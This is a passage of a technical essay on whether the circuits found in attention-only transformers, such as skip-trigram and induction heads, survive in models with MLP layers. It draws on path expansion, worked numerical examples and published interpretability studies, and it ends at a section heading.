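# How circuits found in attention-only transformers carry over to transformers with MLP layers

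## What was worked out without MLP layers, and why an MLP layer interrupts the method

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. It alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what such a network does in terms of its internal computation, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

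In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic got unusually far in reading mechanisms off a transformer's weights by leaving out the MLP layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) describes two mechanisms they found in models with at most two layers: skip-trigram heads, which use an earlier token to adjust the prediction of what follows the current one, and induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Induction heads have since become a standard example in the field, and a long survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses them as a case study in three separate chapters. But the language models that people use do have MLP layers, and to see what might happen to the two mechanisms there, we first need to know what the method required.

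### The transformer block

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, with a matrix W_E. This vector starts off the residual stream, a running sum at each position from which every layer reads and to which it adds. At the far end another matrix, the unembedding W_U, turns the final sum into scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. In between come the blocks, of which GPT-3 has 96. Each block makes two additions to the stream x:

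x ← x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … (the attention heads)

x ← x + m(x) (the MLP layer)

Because nothing else happens to the sum, Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel. What one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it, and any later layer can read it with a matrix multiplication. They leave out biases, which makes no real difference. They also set aside layer normalization, the rescaling that a transformer applies before each read. Most of it folds into the neighbouring matrices, leaving a scaling factor that varies with the input.

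For each position, an attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then uses those weights to bring information back. It forms a query vector W_Q x at the present position and a key vector W_K x at each earlier one. The dot product of the query and a key is the attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern, A. The head also forms a value vector W_V x at each earlier position, averages the values with the weights in A, and writes the result to the stream through an output matrix W_O.

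An attention head's four weight matrices act only in pairs. The product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product W_OV = W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes when it attends there. We can study each circuit separately, and most of what follows depends on this.

An MLP layer uses a matrix to map the residual stream into a wider space, usually four times as wide, whose coordinates are the layer's neurons. It applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value and projects the result back to the stream's width. Models of that period usually used GeLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

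### One attention layer

With the MLP gone and only one layer of heads, the logits are W_U times the embedding plus the heads' outputs. Elhage and colleagues multiply this product out. If tᵢ stands for the token at position i (a long list of zeros with a single one in it), the logits at position i are

W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ_h Σ_j A^h(i, j) · W_U W_OV^h W_E tⱼ

where h runs over the heads and j over the positions up to i. Each summand is one complete route from an input token to the output scores, and this rewriting is the path expansion. The direct route W_U W_E passes through no head. It sees only the present token, so all it can learn is which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

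Every other route runs through one head and is described by two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E lists how strongly a current token B attends to an earlier token A. W_U W_OV W_E lists how much attending to A raises the score of each possible next token C. Together they give skip-trigrams of the form "A … B C". For example, when "keep" appears earlier and "in" is the current token, the head raises the score of "mind". Because no single table covers all three tokens, such a head also makes some characteristic mistakes.

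The expansion is linear in the tokens only if the attention pattern A is held fixed, because A comes from a softmax over products of two token vectors, which is nonlinear. To hold it fixed, we can imagine running the model twice, recording the attention patterns in the first run and forcing the heads to use them in the second. The logits in the second run are then an exact linear function of the tokens. Fixing the patterns is reasonable because we can still use the QK table to explain them, one token pair at a time.

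With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to the weights of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is fully understood but there are too many weights for anyone to hold in their head. They therefore looked for ways to summarize the tables, and above all for a summary of copying, because the largest entries mostly showed heads attending to a token and raising the score of that same token.

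"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses eigenvalues to test whether a head copies. If M = W_U W_OV W_E is the head's output table and v is a mixture of tokens with Mv = λv, then a positive λ means that attending to this mixture raises the scores of the same mixture. A random table has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, while a copying table's eigenvalues should be mostly positive. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the paper's one-layer model copy, which agrees with the results of reading the tables by eye.

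The paper presents the eigenvalue test with caution, because positive eigenvalues mean copying on average, and a few tokens may still lower their own scores. For example, the table with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but its first token lowers its own score.

### Two attention layers and the induction circuit

A second layer of heads can read the first layer's output when forming its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. V-composition chains two movements of information into one longer movement, so the two heads act as a single "virtual" head. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, in ways no single head could imitate. In the small two-layer models, K-composition was the kind that mattered, and it was used to build induction heads.

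Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Byron" and later "Ada" again. Call the tokens "Ada" and "Byron" A and B, and their embeddings a and b. After the second A, the model should predict B, and it does so as follows.

In the first layer, a previous-token head at B's position attends one step back, to A. It reads a, multiplies it by its OV matrix (call it P), and adds the result to the residual stream at B's position. That position now holds b + Pa, where b encodes the current token, B, and Pa encodes the previous token, A, in a different set of directions.

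In the second layer, the induction head sits at the second A and forms its query from a. It forms a key at every earlier position, and at B's position the key comes from b + Pa. With M for the induction head's QK matrix, the score is

aᵀM(b + Pa) = aᵀMb + aᵀMPa

The second term determines where the head attends. If the matrix MP matches tokens with themselves, this term is large exactly where the token before the source position is the same as the current token. This is true of B's position, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then copies B by reading the b part of the stream at that position and raising B's score. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the special start marker at the beginning of the text and adds almost nothing.

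A skip-trigram head can copy B only where learned statistics make B a plausible successor of A. The induction circuit doesn't need these statistics, so random tokens are a strong test of the account. Elhage and colleagues fed their model a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Although nothing in the training data resembled this, the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token.

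They also checked the mechanism in the weights. The account requires the OV table to have mostly positive eigenvalues, because the head copies, and requires the same of the table W_Eᵀ MP W_E, because the key has to match the query token for token. They plotted all heads by both measures, and every induction head was in the extreme corner where both are positive. They argue, it seems correctly, that this result was not guaranteed by picking the heads for their large K-composition and then testing the same term. A large term can have any sign, and nothing in the selection forced the OV side to be positive either.

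This account leaves out virtual heads, which arise when one head reads another's output. To test how much they matter, one can freeze the attention patterns, keep heads from reading each other's outputs, and run the model again to see how much worse it predicts. Virtual heads contributed little to the two-layer model's predictions. Most of the benefit came from single heads, especially those in the second layer. The test can separate these contributions because a model with frozen patterns is a finite sum, and each term passes through a definite number of heads.

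Elhage and colleagues later corrected part of the wiring diagram. They had measured composition between two heads by comparing the overall size of a product such as W_QK W_OV with the sizes of its factors. Their first figure showed strong K-composition with a single first-layer head and no other notable composition. They then found a bug in their matrix library, which reordered the factors. This is valid for computing eigenvalues but not for this measure of size. The faulty measure happened to isolate the link between a previous-token head and an induction head, filtering out most others. In the corrected figure, that link is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

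Even without MLPs, the circuit was somewhat more complex than the two-head description, so one shouldn't expect to find two neatly separated heads in a larger model. A 2022 follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the group's online series, still uses the two-head description as its basic account.

These models add position information only when a head computes its queries and keys, so the residual stream doesn't record a token's position. Models that do keep position vectors in the residual stream, such as GPT-2, can form an induction head in a second way that doesn't depend on MLP layers. An early head fetches the position of the earlier A, and a later head attends to the position after it.

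### An MLP layer between the two heads

Now put an MLP layer after the first layer of heads, where an ordinary transformer has it. It reads the sum b + Pa at B's position and adds its own output. The induction head, one block later, forms its key from

b + Pa + m(b + Pa)

and the score becomes

aᵀMb + aᵀMPa + aᵀM·m(b + Pa)

The first two terms are the old ones. The third is new, and path expansion stops at it. If m were a matrix, m(b + Pa) would fall apart into mb + mPa, and the model would simply have two more routes to tabulate, one starting at B and one at A. The curved function prevents this. Take a single neuron that receives +2 from B and −3 from A, and for easy arithmetic let the function be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

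ReLU(2 − 3) = 0, while ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) = 2

With GeLU, applying the function to the sum of A's −3 and B's +2 gives about −0.16, while applying it to each input and adding the results gives about 1.95. Defining A's share as the change in output when A is removed doesn't separate the two contributions either, because that change depends on B. With ReLU, A's −3 lowers the output by 2 if B supplies +2, by 3 if B supplies +5, and not at all if B supplies −1.

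Only the neuron's activation function interrupts the method. The input to that function is still a sum over tokens and heads, which Elhage and colleagues write out for a one-layer model, and the neuron's output to the residual stream is a fixed vector times a number. If we could describe what each neuron detects, we could continue the explanation through the MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues had little success with this, except for a group of neurons about 5% of the way through a model that often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. An MLP could detect a short phrase once a previous-token head has put two neighbouring tokens into one vector, so these neurons may well work on sums like b + Pa.

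The query at the second A also comes from an embedding, a head's output and an MLP's output. With three parts in the query and three in the key, the attention score is a sum of nine products, and only four of them contain no MLP output. The value that the OV circuit copies also contains MLP output.

The term aᵀMPa is still there, unchanged. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a head's output can reach later layers without passing through the MLP. Heads in an ordinary transformer can therefore still interact directly with each other and with the embeddings, which is the main reason Elhage and colleagues expected their results to carry over in part. They reported that large models form many induction heads, built on K-composition with a previous-token head, and left the evidence for their next paper.

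The architecture guarantees that the direct term exists, but its effect has to be measured and may be small. The MLP's output may contain something close to −Pa, which would cancel the message. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons that read a direction in the stream and write its negative, possibly to free up room. Layer normalization can also weaken the term, because the more an MLP adds to the stream, the more the rescaling shrinks everything else in it, including Pa. Finally, the MLP may do the matching better than the direct term does, in which case training would have had little reason to keep the direct term strong.

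Where the mixing starts depends on the model's architecture. In the Pythia models, a family of openly released language models that researchers often use for this kind of work, the heads and the MLP of a block run in parallel on the same input. The MLP does not receive the output of the heads in its own block, so the first MLP to receive b + Pa is the one in the next block.

### How large the gap is

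Elhage and colleagues use parameter counts to estimate how much of a transformer can be understood while ignoring its MLP layers. MLP layers hold two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. For a stream of width d, a layer's four attention matrices have about 4d² entries together, and the MLP's two matrices, each of size d by 4d, have 8d². The share that can be understood while ignoring MLPs is below the remaining one third, because many attention heads read what MLPs wrote or write what MLPs will read. Elhage and colleagues do not say how far below, and they call the lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work.

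An MLP layer's parameter count is a poor guide to how much its nonlinearity matters, though. Even a large MLP would interfere little with path expansion if it behaved almost like a matrix. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) tested how close MLP layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models are to linear. He fitted the best linear substitute for an MLP layer on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, swapped it in, and measured the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

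For many layers, replacing the MLP raised perplexity only slightly. The smallest rise in GPT-2 Medium was 1.6%, and no layer in GPT-2 Large had a rise above 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the rise was below 4% for a long run of middle layers but 513% for the first layer. In the smaller Pythia models, the largest rise among the layers he tried came a little later, at the layer he numbers 2 in Pythia-160M (118%) and the one he numbers 6 in Pythia-410M (29%).

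Middle MLPs may be close enough to linear that one could expand an induction circuit through them with modest error. But in the Pythia models, linear approximation works worst in early layers, where an MLP is likely to lie between a previous-token head and the induction heads that depend on it. The result also comes from a single-author preprint, covers one layer at a time, and is an average over ordinary text. Balogh found that the nonlinearity matters very little for most tokens and a lot for a few, so a small average could hide a large effect on the few tokens where induction decides the prediction.

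One could also freeze the MLP, as was done with the attention patterns. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for models of the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. It holds the activation functions, the normalization and the softmax at the values they take on one input. The whole network then becomes a linear map that reproduces the original output almost exactly, but only for that input.

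Frozen attention patterns, like frozen MLP factors, are specific to one input, but freezing attention helps much more. It leaves the table W_U W_OV W_E, which is the same for every text, and the QK table explains the frozen patterns. Freezing an MLP layer fixes a separate factor for each neuron at each position, which leaves no fixed table from tokens to outputs. A model the size of GPT-3 has 49,152 of these factors per layer and position, and each depends on everything added to the residual stream up to that point.

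Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that an MLP neuron can be implemented as a very small attention head. The proof works for the activation function SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1, and for stretched versions of it, one of which differs from GeLU by at most about 0.02.

Let x be the number that reaches the neuron. The head that replaces it has an internal dimension of one and can attend only to its own position and an added "bias" token. It gives its own position a score of 0 and the bias token a score of −x, which the softmax turns into the weights σ(x) and σ(−x). The value at its own position is x and the value at the bias token is 0, so the head's output is x·σ(x), the same as the neuron's. Replacing every neuron with such a head turns any transformer of this type into an attention-only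 transformer.

Huben and Morris hoped that their result would let researchers reuse the techniques for attention heads on MLP layers. Their construction moves the nonlinearity out of the activation function and into the attention pattern, so path expansion can split the output by source only if the pattern is held fixed. For the neuron from before, with +2 from B and −3 from A, x = −1 and the attention weight on its own position is σ(−1), about 0.27. With that weight frozen, the output splits into 0.54 from B and −0.81 from A, which add up to −0.27. But the weight depends on both tokens. With B alone, it would have been 0.88, and B's contribution would have been 1.76. Explaining the attention pattern therefore still requires considering A and B together.

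The conversion adds 49,152 heads to the 96 already in each layer of GPT-3. The model's MLP layers have twice as many parameters as its attention layers, but Huben and Morris estimate that they convert to about five hundred times as many heads. They regard scale as the main obstacle to using their result, and suggest that the ratio of heads better reflects why MLP layers have been so hard to interpret.

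### Four tests of transfer

Algebra alone therefore cannot show whether a circuit from an attention-only model has carried over to a model with MLPs. The evidence has to come from trained models. The claim that "induction heads exist there too" can mean at least four things, which need different tests.

*Same behaviour* refers only to what the head observably does. To test for an induction head, researchers feed the model a sequence of random tokens followed by a repeat of that sequence. They measure how much the head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, which is its prefix-matching score. They also check that the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Researchers run this test most often because both properties are easy to measure.

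Testing whether a head plays the *same causal role* requires an intervention such as ablation, which removes the head's output or overwrites it with something uninformative. The test is whether the model then loses the same ability that the attention-only model would have lost, and to about the same degree. A head may attend in all the right places and still matter little, because an MLP or another head supplies the same prediction.

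*Same wiring* is about how the head comes to attend where it does. In the attention-only circuit, the head's key reads the output of a previous-token head through the direct term aᵀMPa. With MLPs present, a head with a perfect prefix-matching score may get its match through m(b + Pa) instead, or may need both. It may also use position vectors as described above, and would then fail this test for a reason unrelated to MLPs.

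*Same coverage* compares how much of the model's behaviour the account explains. In a one-layer attention-only model, the account covered everything, in the limited sense that every term of the expansion could be inspected. In the two-layer model, ablations showed which terms could safely be left out. With MLPs, a table of tokens always leaves some of the behaviour out. A head could pass the other three tests on repeated random tokens and still explain only a small part of how the model uses an earlier passage of ordinary prose, which is more often paraphrased later than repeated exactly.

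## Skip-trigram heads once an MLP can combine tokens

A skip-trigram head uses two tables that each cover only two of its three tokens, so it raises the logits of some wrong continuations. An MLP layer after the head receives the earlier token A and the current token B in a single vector and could respond to that specific pair. This makes skip-trigrams a good first case for studying what an MLP layer changes.

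### What the heads learned

Most heads in the one-layer model copy. A copying head raises the score of the token it attends to and, to a lesser extent, the scores of similar tokens. Its QK table makes it attend only to tokens that could plausibly come next, so it copies a token only where it would fit.

Tokenization produces an odd variant. Tokenizers usually store a name together with the space before it, so " Ralph" is one token. After an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the same name may split into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph". This resembles induction, since the head continues a word that has already occurred, but it depends on associations learned in training.

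Other entries in the tables encode specific knowledge about text. When "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the logit for "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Some entries complete LaTeX commands or HTML codes. A few heads attend mostly by position, to the current token or the one before it.

Reading such tables one entry at a time is risky. The model may have an association even when its entry is near zero, because another head may already supply it. QK entries for different present tokens also aren't on a common scale, because the softmax is applied separately for each present token.

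Three tokens is also a somewhat arbitrary limit. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses "skip n-grams" of any length to classify heads. Its list includes abbreviations such as "N.A.S.A.", words that follow a closing quotation mark, and verbs split by their object, as in "prevent … from" and "keep … safe". The list is incomplete.

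### Why one head gets some continuations wrong

Take a single head and fix the earlier token A. When the present token is B, the head adds to the score of C the amount

f(A, B) · g(A, C)

where f is the attention from B to A and g is the OV table's entry for A and C. Neither factor contains both B and C. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". With invented numbers, let the attention to "keep" be 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "at", and let the OV table give 5 to "mind" and 4 to "bay". The head then adds these amounts:

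| Context | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| keep … at | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The head raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" along with the real phrases, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The OV table favours "mind" over "bay", and the ratio between them is 5 to 4 in both the "in" row and the "at" row, so the head adds more to "at mind" than to "at bay".

Elhage and colleagues call these cases bugs and report seeing them often, although they chose their printed examples partly because they were interesting. They think the head probably still helps the model overall, since it helps predict two real phrases, even though it also raises the probability of two unlikely ones.

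The restriction applies to each head separately. Two heads can get all four combinations right if one attends from "in" to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind", while the other attends from "at" to "keep" and raises the logit of "bay". But a model with twelve heads has too few to do this for every pair of phrases it might confuse.

The direct path from embedding to output can also help. It adds a fixed amount for each pair of B and C, whatever came earlier. Ordinary text has "in mind" far more often than "in bay", and "at bay" far more often than "at mind". Suppose the direct path therefore gives the right word a lead of 5 in both cases. After "keep … in", "mind" then leads by 5.8. After "keep … at", "bay" leads by 4.4, despite the head's slight preference for "mind". The error is still in the head's tables but would hardly show in the model's predictions.

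This correction fails when the wrong pair is common in other contexts. A head that raises both "leave … in peace" and "leave … at home" also raises "leave … at peace", and the direct path can't lower "at peace" without also lowering it in sentences about countries that are at peace. Correcting such cases requires something that responds to A and B together.

### Skip-trigrams compete for attention

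So far we have treated a head's effect as a sum of separate skip-trigrams, one for each earlier token. Elhage and colleagues likewise describe one-layer attention-only models as a bigram model plus several skip-trigram models. Because of the softmax, however, the model is not mathematically equivalent to a set of independent skip-trigrams.

For example, suppose a text starts with "red" or "blue", continues with "cat" or "dog", and then has a colon. The next token should be "yes" after "red cat" and "blue dog", and "no" after "red dog" and "blue cat". A set of skip-trigrams gives "yes" a lead over "no" equal to one number for the colour (r for red, b for blue) plus one for the animal (c for cat, d for dog). Any constant from the colon can be included in r and b. To get all four cases right, r + c and b + d must be positive, and r + d and b + c must be negative. But both pairs add up to r +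 b + c + d, which cannot be both positive and negative, so no set of skip-trigrams can do the task.

Two attention heads in one layer can solve the task. At the colon, the first head gives "blue" an attention score of 10, "cat" and "dog" a score of 5, and everything else 0. If "blue" is present, it gets about 99% of the attention, and because the OV output for "blue" is zero, the head contributes almost nothing. If the colour is "red", about 99% of the attention goes to the animal, and the head raises the logit of "yes" for "cat" and "no" for "dog". The second head swaps the scores for "red" and "blue", so it contributes almost nothing when "red" is present. When the colour is "blue", it raises the logit of "no" for "cat" and "yes" for "dog".

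We can't interpret an attention score in these heads without comparing it to the scores of the other tokens in the text. A score of 5 for "cat" can give "cat" nearly all of the attention in one text and almost none in another. In a language model, a head that completes legal phrases might switch off in program code because it attends strongly to curly brackets and writes nothing when it does. Someone who read only the head's largest skip-trigrams would miss this.

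The tables are still useful, even though the counterexample rules out a strict equivalence. Elhage and colleagues note that an attention pattern technically depends on every earlier token, but that once the pattern is known, a token's effect on the output depends only on that token. We can therefore keep skip-trigrams as the units and add that they compete for attention, with a strength set by the QK table. How much trained heads rely on this competition is an empirical question that we can't answer from the tables alone, because the answer depends on which tokens occur together in real text.

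An attention layer thus has one way to make earlier tokens interact without an MLP. This doesn't fix the error with "keep", because competition from other tokens can reduce the attention to "keep" but scales the effect on "mind" and "bay" by the same factor.

### A neuron that needs both tokens

Now add an MLP layer after the heads. In a model with one block, a neuron's input before the activation function is

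u W_E tᵢ + Σ_h Σ_j A^h(i, j) · u W_OV^h W_E tⱼ + bias

where u is the row of weights with which the neuron reads the residual stream. The rest is as in the path expansion of the logits, with a neuron in place of an output token. It lists how much each present token excites the neuron, and how much each earlier token does if a given head attends to it.

Suppose that "keep" adds 1 when a head attends to it, that "in" adds 1 as the present token, and that the bias is −1.5. With ReLU as the activation function, the neuron behaves as follows:

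| Context | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| keep … at | 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| "in" without "keep" | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| neither | −1.5 | 0 |

The neuron fires only for the pair "keep … in". If it adds 8 times its output to the score of "mind", then "mind" gains 4 after "keep … in" and nothing in the other contexts, while "bay" gains nothing in any of them. A second neuron can raise "bay" after "keep … at" in the same way. The head then no longer has to raise either word's score itself. It only needs to copy information about the earlier "keep" to the current position.

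A neuron can also handle the case that the direct path could not. If it fires only when both "leave" and "at" are present, it can make "peace" less likely in that context without affecting "at peace" elsewhere.

The example assumes that the head puts all its attention on "keep". With attention a, the neuron's input is a − 0.5, so the neuron is inactive unless more than half of the attention goes to "keep". In a long text with many competing tokens, the neuron could fail to detect the phrase.

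One could instead change the attention layer. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) proposes a form of attention in which each score can depend on three positions at once, and uses the skip-trigram errors as one of its examples. In its plain form, the computation for this attention grows with the cube of the text's length, rather than the square as in ordinary attention, although the paper also describes ways to reduce this. An MLP layer avoids the cubic growth because the heads have already brought the relevant tokens to one position.

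### Reading the triples through an MLP

Training may not produce neurons like the one above. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) examines what an MLP does with skip-trigrams in a one-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. The transformer's MLP is a bilinear layer, whose weights are easier to interpret than those of a standard MLP. Each of its neurons computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them, with no activation function.

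Let b be the present token's embedding and Pa what a head brings over from an earlier token. For a neuron with weight vectors w and v, the output is

(w·(b + Pa)) (v·(b + Pa)) = (w·b)(v·b) + [(w·b)(v·Pa) + (w·Pa)(v·b)] + (w·Pa)(v·Pa)

The first term depends only on the present token and adds to the model's bigrams. The term in square brackets depends on both tokens. Each neuron also has its own output weights, so a sum over many neurons can give different amounts to "in mind", "in bay", "at mind" and "at bay". The resulting skip-trigram table isn't limited to the factored form, and with the attention pattern held fixed, we can compute it exactly from the weights. The algebra is this simple because Pearce and colleagues left out layer normalization and biases.

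Among the skip-trigrams that end in a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights in one head were for a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or a colon. Several other heads handle the closing mark. So skip-trigrams survive in a model with an MLP, but the head's OV table no longer contains the whole prediction, because the MLP adds a part that depends on the pair of tokens.

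Pearce and colleagues also found signs that the MLP counteracts the heads. They decomposed the layer's interactions for the output "swim" into eigenvectors, each of which raises or lowers the output's score depending on how well the input matches it. Some raise the score in sensible contexts, such as when the subject is an aquatic animal, but a strong one lowers it when words related to swimming have already appeared. Pearce and colleagues saw the same pattern for other output tokens.

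Pearce and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because the heads have already added a crude skip-trigram prediction to the residual stream, and the MLP cancels it in favour of a better one based on more tokens. If they are right, the heads still make factored predictions, and the OV table of such a head might still raise the logit for "bay" after "keep … in" even though the whole model does not. The obvious test would be to ablate the negative eigenvectors and see whether the crude predictions return.

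The model is also very small, with one layer and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. But bilinear layers resemble the gated MLP layers in current models such as Llama and Mistral, which also multiply two sums but first pass one of them through an activation function. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, to use bilinear layers, training it on about 105 million tokens. One could therefore look for the same triples in a larger model, though with more layers the heads' inputs would no longer be plain token embeddings.

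### Heads that feed next-token neurons

Another approach is to start from neurons with a known effect on the output. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The output weights of such a neuron point towards the embedding of one token, so the neuron raises that token's score when it fires.

In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 strongest such neurons in each of the last five layers. For each neuron, they kept the 20 passages that activated it most, out of 10,000 from the Pile, a large public text collection. On each passage, they computed the dot product of every earlier head's output with the neuron's input weights, which is what that head adds to the neuron's input. They counted a head as active if this dot product was more than two standard deviations above the average.

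One head was active for the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". This is a skip-trigram with "as" for both A and C, and "early" or "high" for B. In an attention-only model, a copying head could directly make the second "as" more likely, but here the head contributes at least partly through a neuron. For the "number" neuron, one head was active in phrases about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and another in phrases like "mobile number" and "passport number".

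To check whether such examples are typical, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then use that description to predict the head's activity on ten new passages. Each description's score was the average of two shares, the share of "active" predictions that were correct and the share of "inactive" predictions that were correct, so guessing should score about 0.5. The mean score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575. In all the models they tested, the mean was higher for heads than for randomly chosen neurons, but the descriptions of most heads can't have been very good.

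GPT-4 was part of the problem. It failed to describe heads that were active when a phrase was being repeated, because each passage repeated a different phrase and GPT-4 looked for a shared topic. These heads may well have been induction heads.

Neo and colleagues also ablated heads by setting their output to zero. This lowered the probability of the neuron's token more in passages where the head was active, and the difference was statistically clear in three sizes of GPT-2. But the drop was small compared with the original probability. They suggest that similar heads may be active in the same contexts, or that later heads may compensate when one is removed. A model with only twelve heads has less of this backup, so a single skip-trigram head may matter less in a larger model even where the behaviour carries over.

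The ablation doesn't show that the effect went through the neuron, because setting a head to zero also removes whatever it adds directly to the logits and to other neurons. The attribution score, as Neo and colleagues define it, includes heads in the neuron's own layer, but in Pythia the neuron doesn't receive those heads' output.

Their results show that heads supply context to neurons that predict particular words, which is half of the conjunction example. Their method was not designed to tell whether a neuron needs two tokens at once, since they chose passages in which the neuron already fired strongly. Evidence that a neuron requires both "keep" and "in" would come from passages where a head brings over "keep" but the current token is not "in", and the neuron does not fire.

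### Adding evidence instead of combining tokens

A model may not need a conjunction neuron, even when the right answer depends on two parts of the text. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so they could split its direct effect on the logits into a part from the subject, "The Colosseum", and a part from the relation, "is in the country of".

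"Summing Up the Facts" describes "subject heads", which get more than ten times as much of their effect from the subject as from the relation. These heads raise the logits of facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. For example, when a prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country, a subject head raises the logit of "basketball". "Relation heads" have the opposite ratio and raise the logits of many countries or many sports, whoever the subject is. "Mixed heads" do some of both. The MLP layers at the final position also raise the logits of many answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one.

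The correct answer gets the highest logit because it is the only one that both the subject heads and the relation heads promote. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then gets a total of 4 and the others get 2 each. If these were the only three candidates, the softmax would give "Italy" a probability of about 79%.

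Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2 and 1 if it is divisible by 3, then compares the sum with 1.5. The conjunction neuron does the same arithmetic, but it applies the threshold before anything reaches the output, so a wrong combination adds nothing. With addition, the comparison comes only at the end, so wrong answers keep part of their score. Chughtai and colleagues found many wrong answers of both kinds high among the model's predictions. They think this does little harm, because the softmax turns a moderate lead in the logits into a large lead in probability.

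A subject head that raises "basketball" after "country of" produces much the same error as a skip-trigram head that raises "bay" after "keep … in". In both cases, what the head writes depends on the earlier token, and the current context can only change how much the head attends to that token. Chughtai and colleagues note that subject heads sometimes depend on the relation in this way, through their attention pattern. The behaviour and its error therefore carry over to a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

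Chughtai and colleagues build on earlier evidence that early MLP layers look up facts about a subject and store them at the subject's last token. Unlike a skip-trigram head in an attention-only model, a subject head reads this enriched vector, so a table from plain token embeddings to output scores would not explain what it does. When the researchers applied the OV circuits of individual heads to enriched subjects, the results were easy to interpret. For example, one head gave a sport for athletes and none for Stephen Hawking.

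The MLP layers presumably combine tokens earlier in the prompt, at the name, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the player. Their direct effect at the end of the prompt hardly depends on the subject, so their neurons don't seem to detect the combination of subject and relation there.

Chughtai and colleagues wrote their small set of prompts by hand and kept only those where the model ranked the correct answer among its top ten, so the results cover successful recall of simple facts. They mostly measured direct effects on the logits, which exclude any effect an MLP has through later layers. Replacing the outputs of the top few relation heads with outputs from other prompts did not reduce performance on average, which supports the claim that these heads ignore the subject. Their preliminary results suggest that the heads ignore the subject less in larger models.

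### What the errors cost

Elhage and colleagues left open how much skip-trigram errors increase a model's loss and whether the errors persist in larger models, where they expected other effects to only partly hide them. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of either. The misfiring subject heads are relevant to the second question, but they show a related error in only one kind of prompt, and Chughtai and colleagues did not estimate how much it increases loss.

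To answer the first question, one could subtract the wrong contributions from the logits of an attention-only model and measure how much its predictions improve. This is a better test than comparing the loss of a one-layer model with and without an MLP, because the MLP also learns many things unrelated to these errors. The weights alone don't show which contributions are wrong, but one could count a triple as an error if an earlier A makes the head raise the logit of C after B, even though it doesn't make C more likely there in the training text. One would have to subtract these contributions with the direct path and the other heads still running, since they may already correct most of the errors. Measured this way, "keep … in bay" might raise the loss very little, while "leave … at peace" might raise it rather more.

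## Small models trained with and without MLP layers

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) provides something close to a matched comparison for induction heads. It reports the same measurements on pairs of small transformers, one trained with MLP layers and one without. The paper's main question is whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict later tokens better because it has seen the earlier ones. It therefore has good evidence on whether the heads behave alike in the two kinds of model, but much less on whether they work alike inside.

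### The models and the scores

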